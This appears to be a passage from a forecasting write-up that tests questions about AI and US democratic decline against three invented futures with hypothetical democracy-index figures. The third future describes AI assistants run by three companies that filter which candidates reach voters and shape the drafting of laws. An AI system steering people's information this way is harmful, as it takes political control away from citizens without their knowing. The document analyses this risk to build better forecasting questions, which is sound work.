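Question B covers the possibility that democracy weakens without anyone gaining power, for example during prolonged unrest. Question C runs to 2037 because the winner of the 2036 presidential election takes office that January. If a decline continues past this election, voters will have had a chance to reverse it, though it may still be reversible. Question D tests only whether the government used AI, and Question E tests only whether that use coincided with a decline.

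### Three invented futures

In the first future, federal agencies use AI to identify protest organizers and put thousands of them under surveillance. A court establishes this in 2034, but the president ignores the ruling, and his party wins again in 2036.

In the second, a president fills the courts with loyalists and pressures broadcasters without using AI. The opposition wins in 2036 and restores most of the checks.

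In the third, elections stay free and the courts independent. But three companies run the AI assistants that nearly everyone uses for news, and members of Congress rely on the same assistants to draft laws. Candidates the companies dislike rarely reach voters, and no law against the companies' interests passes.

| | AI surveillance | Loyal courts | Company rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDI for 2026, 2035 and 2037 | 0.57, 0.38, 0.36 | 0.57, 0.43, 0.62 | 0.57, 0.54, 0.54 |
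| Average constraints for 2026 and 2035 | 0.72, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| A. Decline | Yes | Yes | No |
| B. Executive power | Yes | Yes | No |
| C. Persistence | Yes | No | No |
| D. Political use of AI | Yes | No | No |
| E. Both | Yes | No | No |

The new questions distinguish the first two futures well. The second future would probably have led to a dispute about AI's role under the weak draft, but the resolver can now record that the decline was temporary and that no political use of AI was documented.

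In the third future, the answer to all five questions is no, even though most people have lost control over their government and AI made this possible. V-Dem's experts notice some loss of media diversity, but the LDI falls by only 0.03. Question B is about the president's power, which hasn't grown. Question D doesn't apply because the companies are not federal bodies.

Extending D to private companies wouldn't help. Social networks already use ranking algorithms on political posts, so that version would resolve yes in almost any future. A question about market share might not detect the change either, because the three companies could have had the same shares ten years earlier, before anyone relied on their assistants to write laws. A writer could ask whether most members of Congress will use one company's system to draft bills, but that question would detect company rule only if it took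 the form the writer imagined in 2026.
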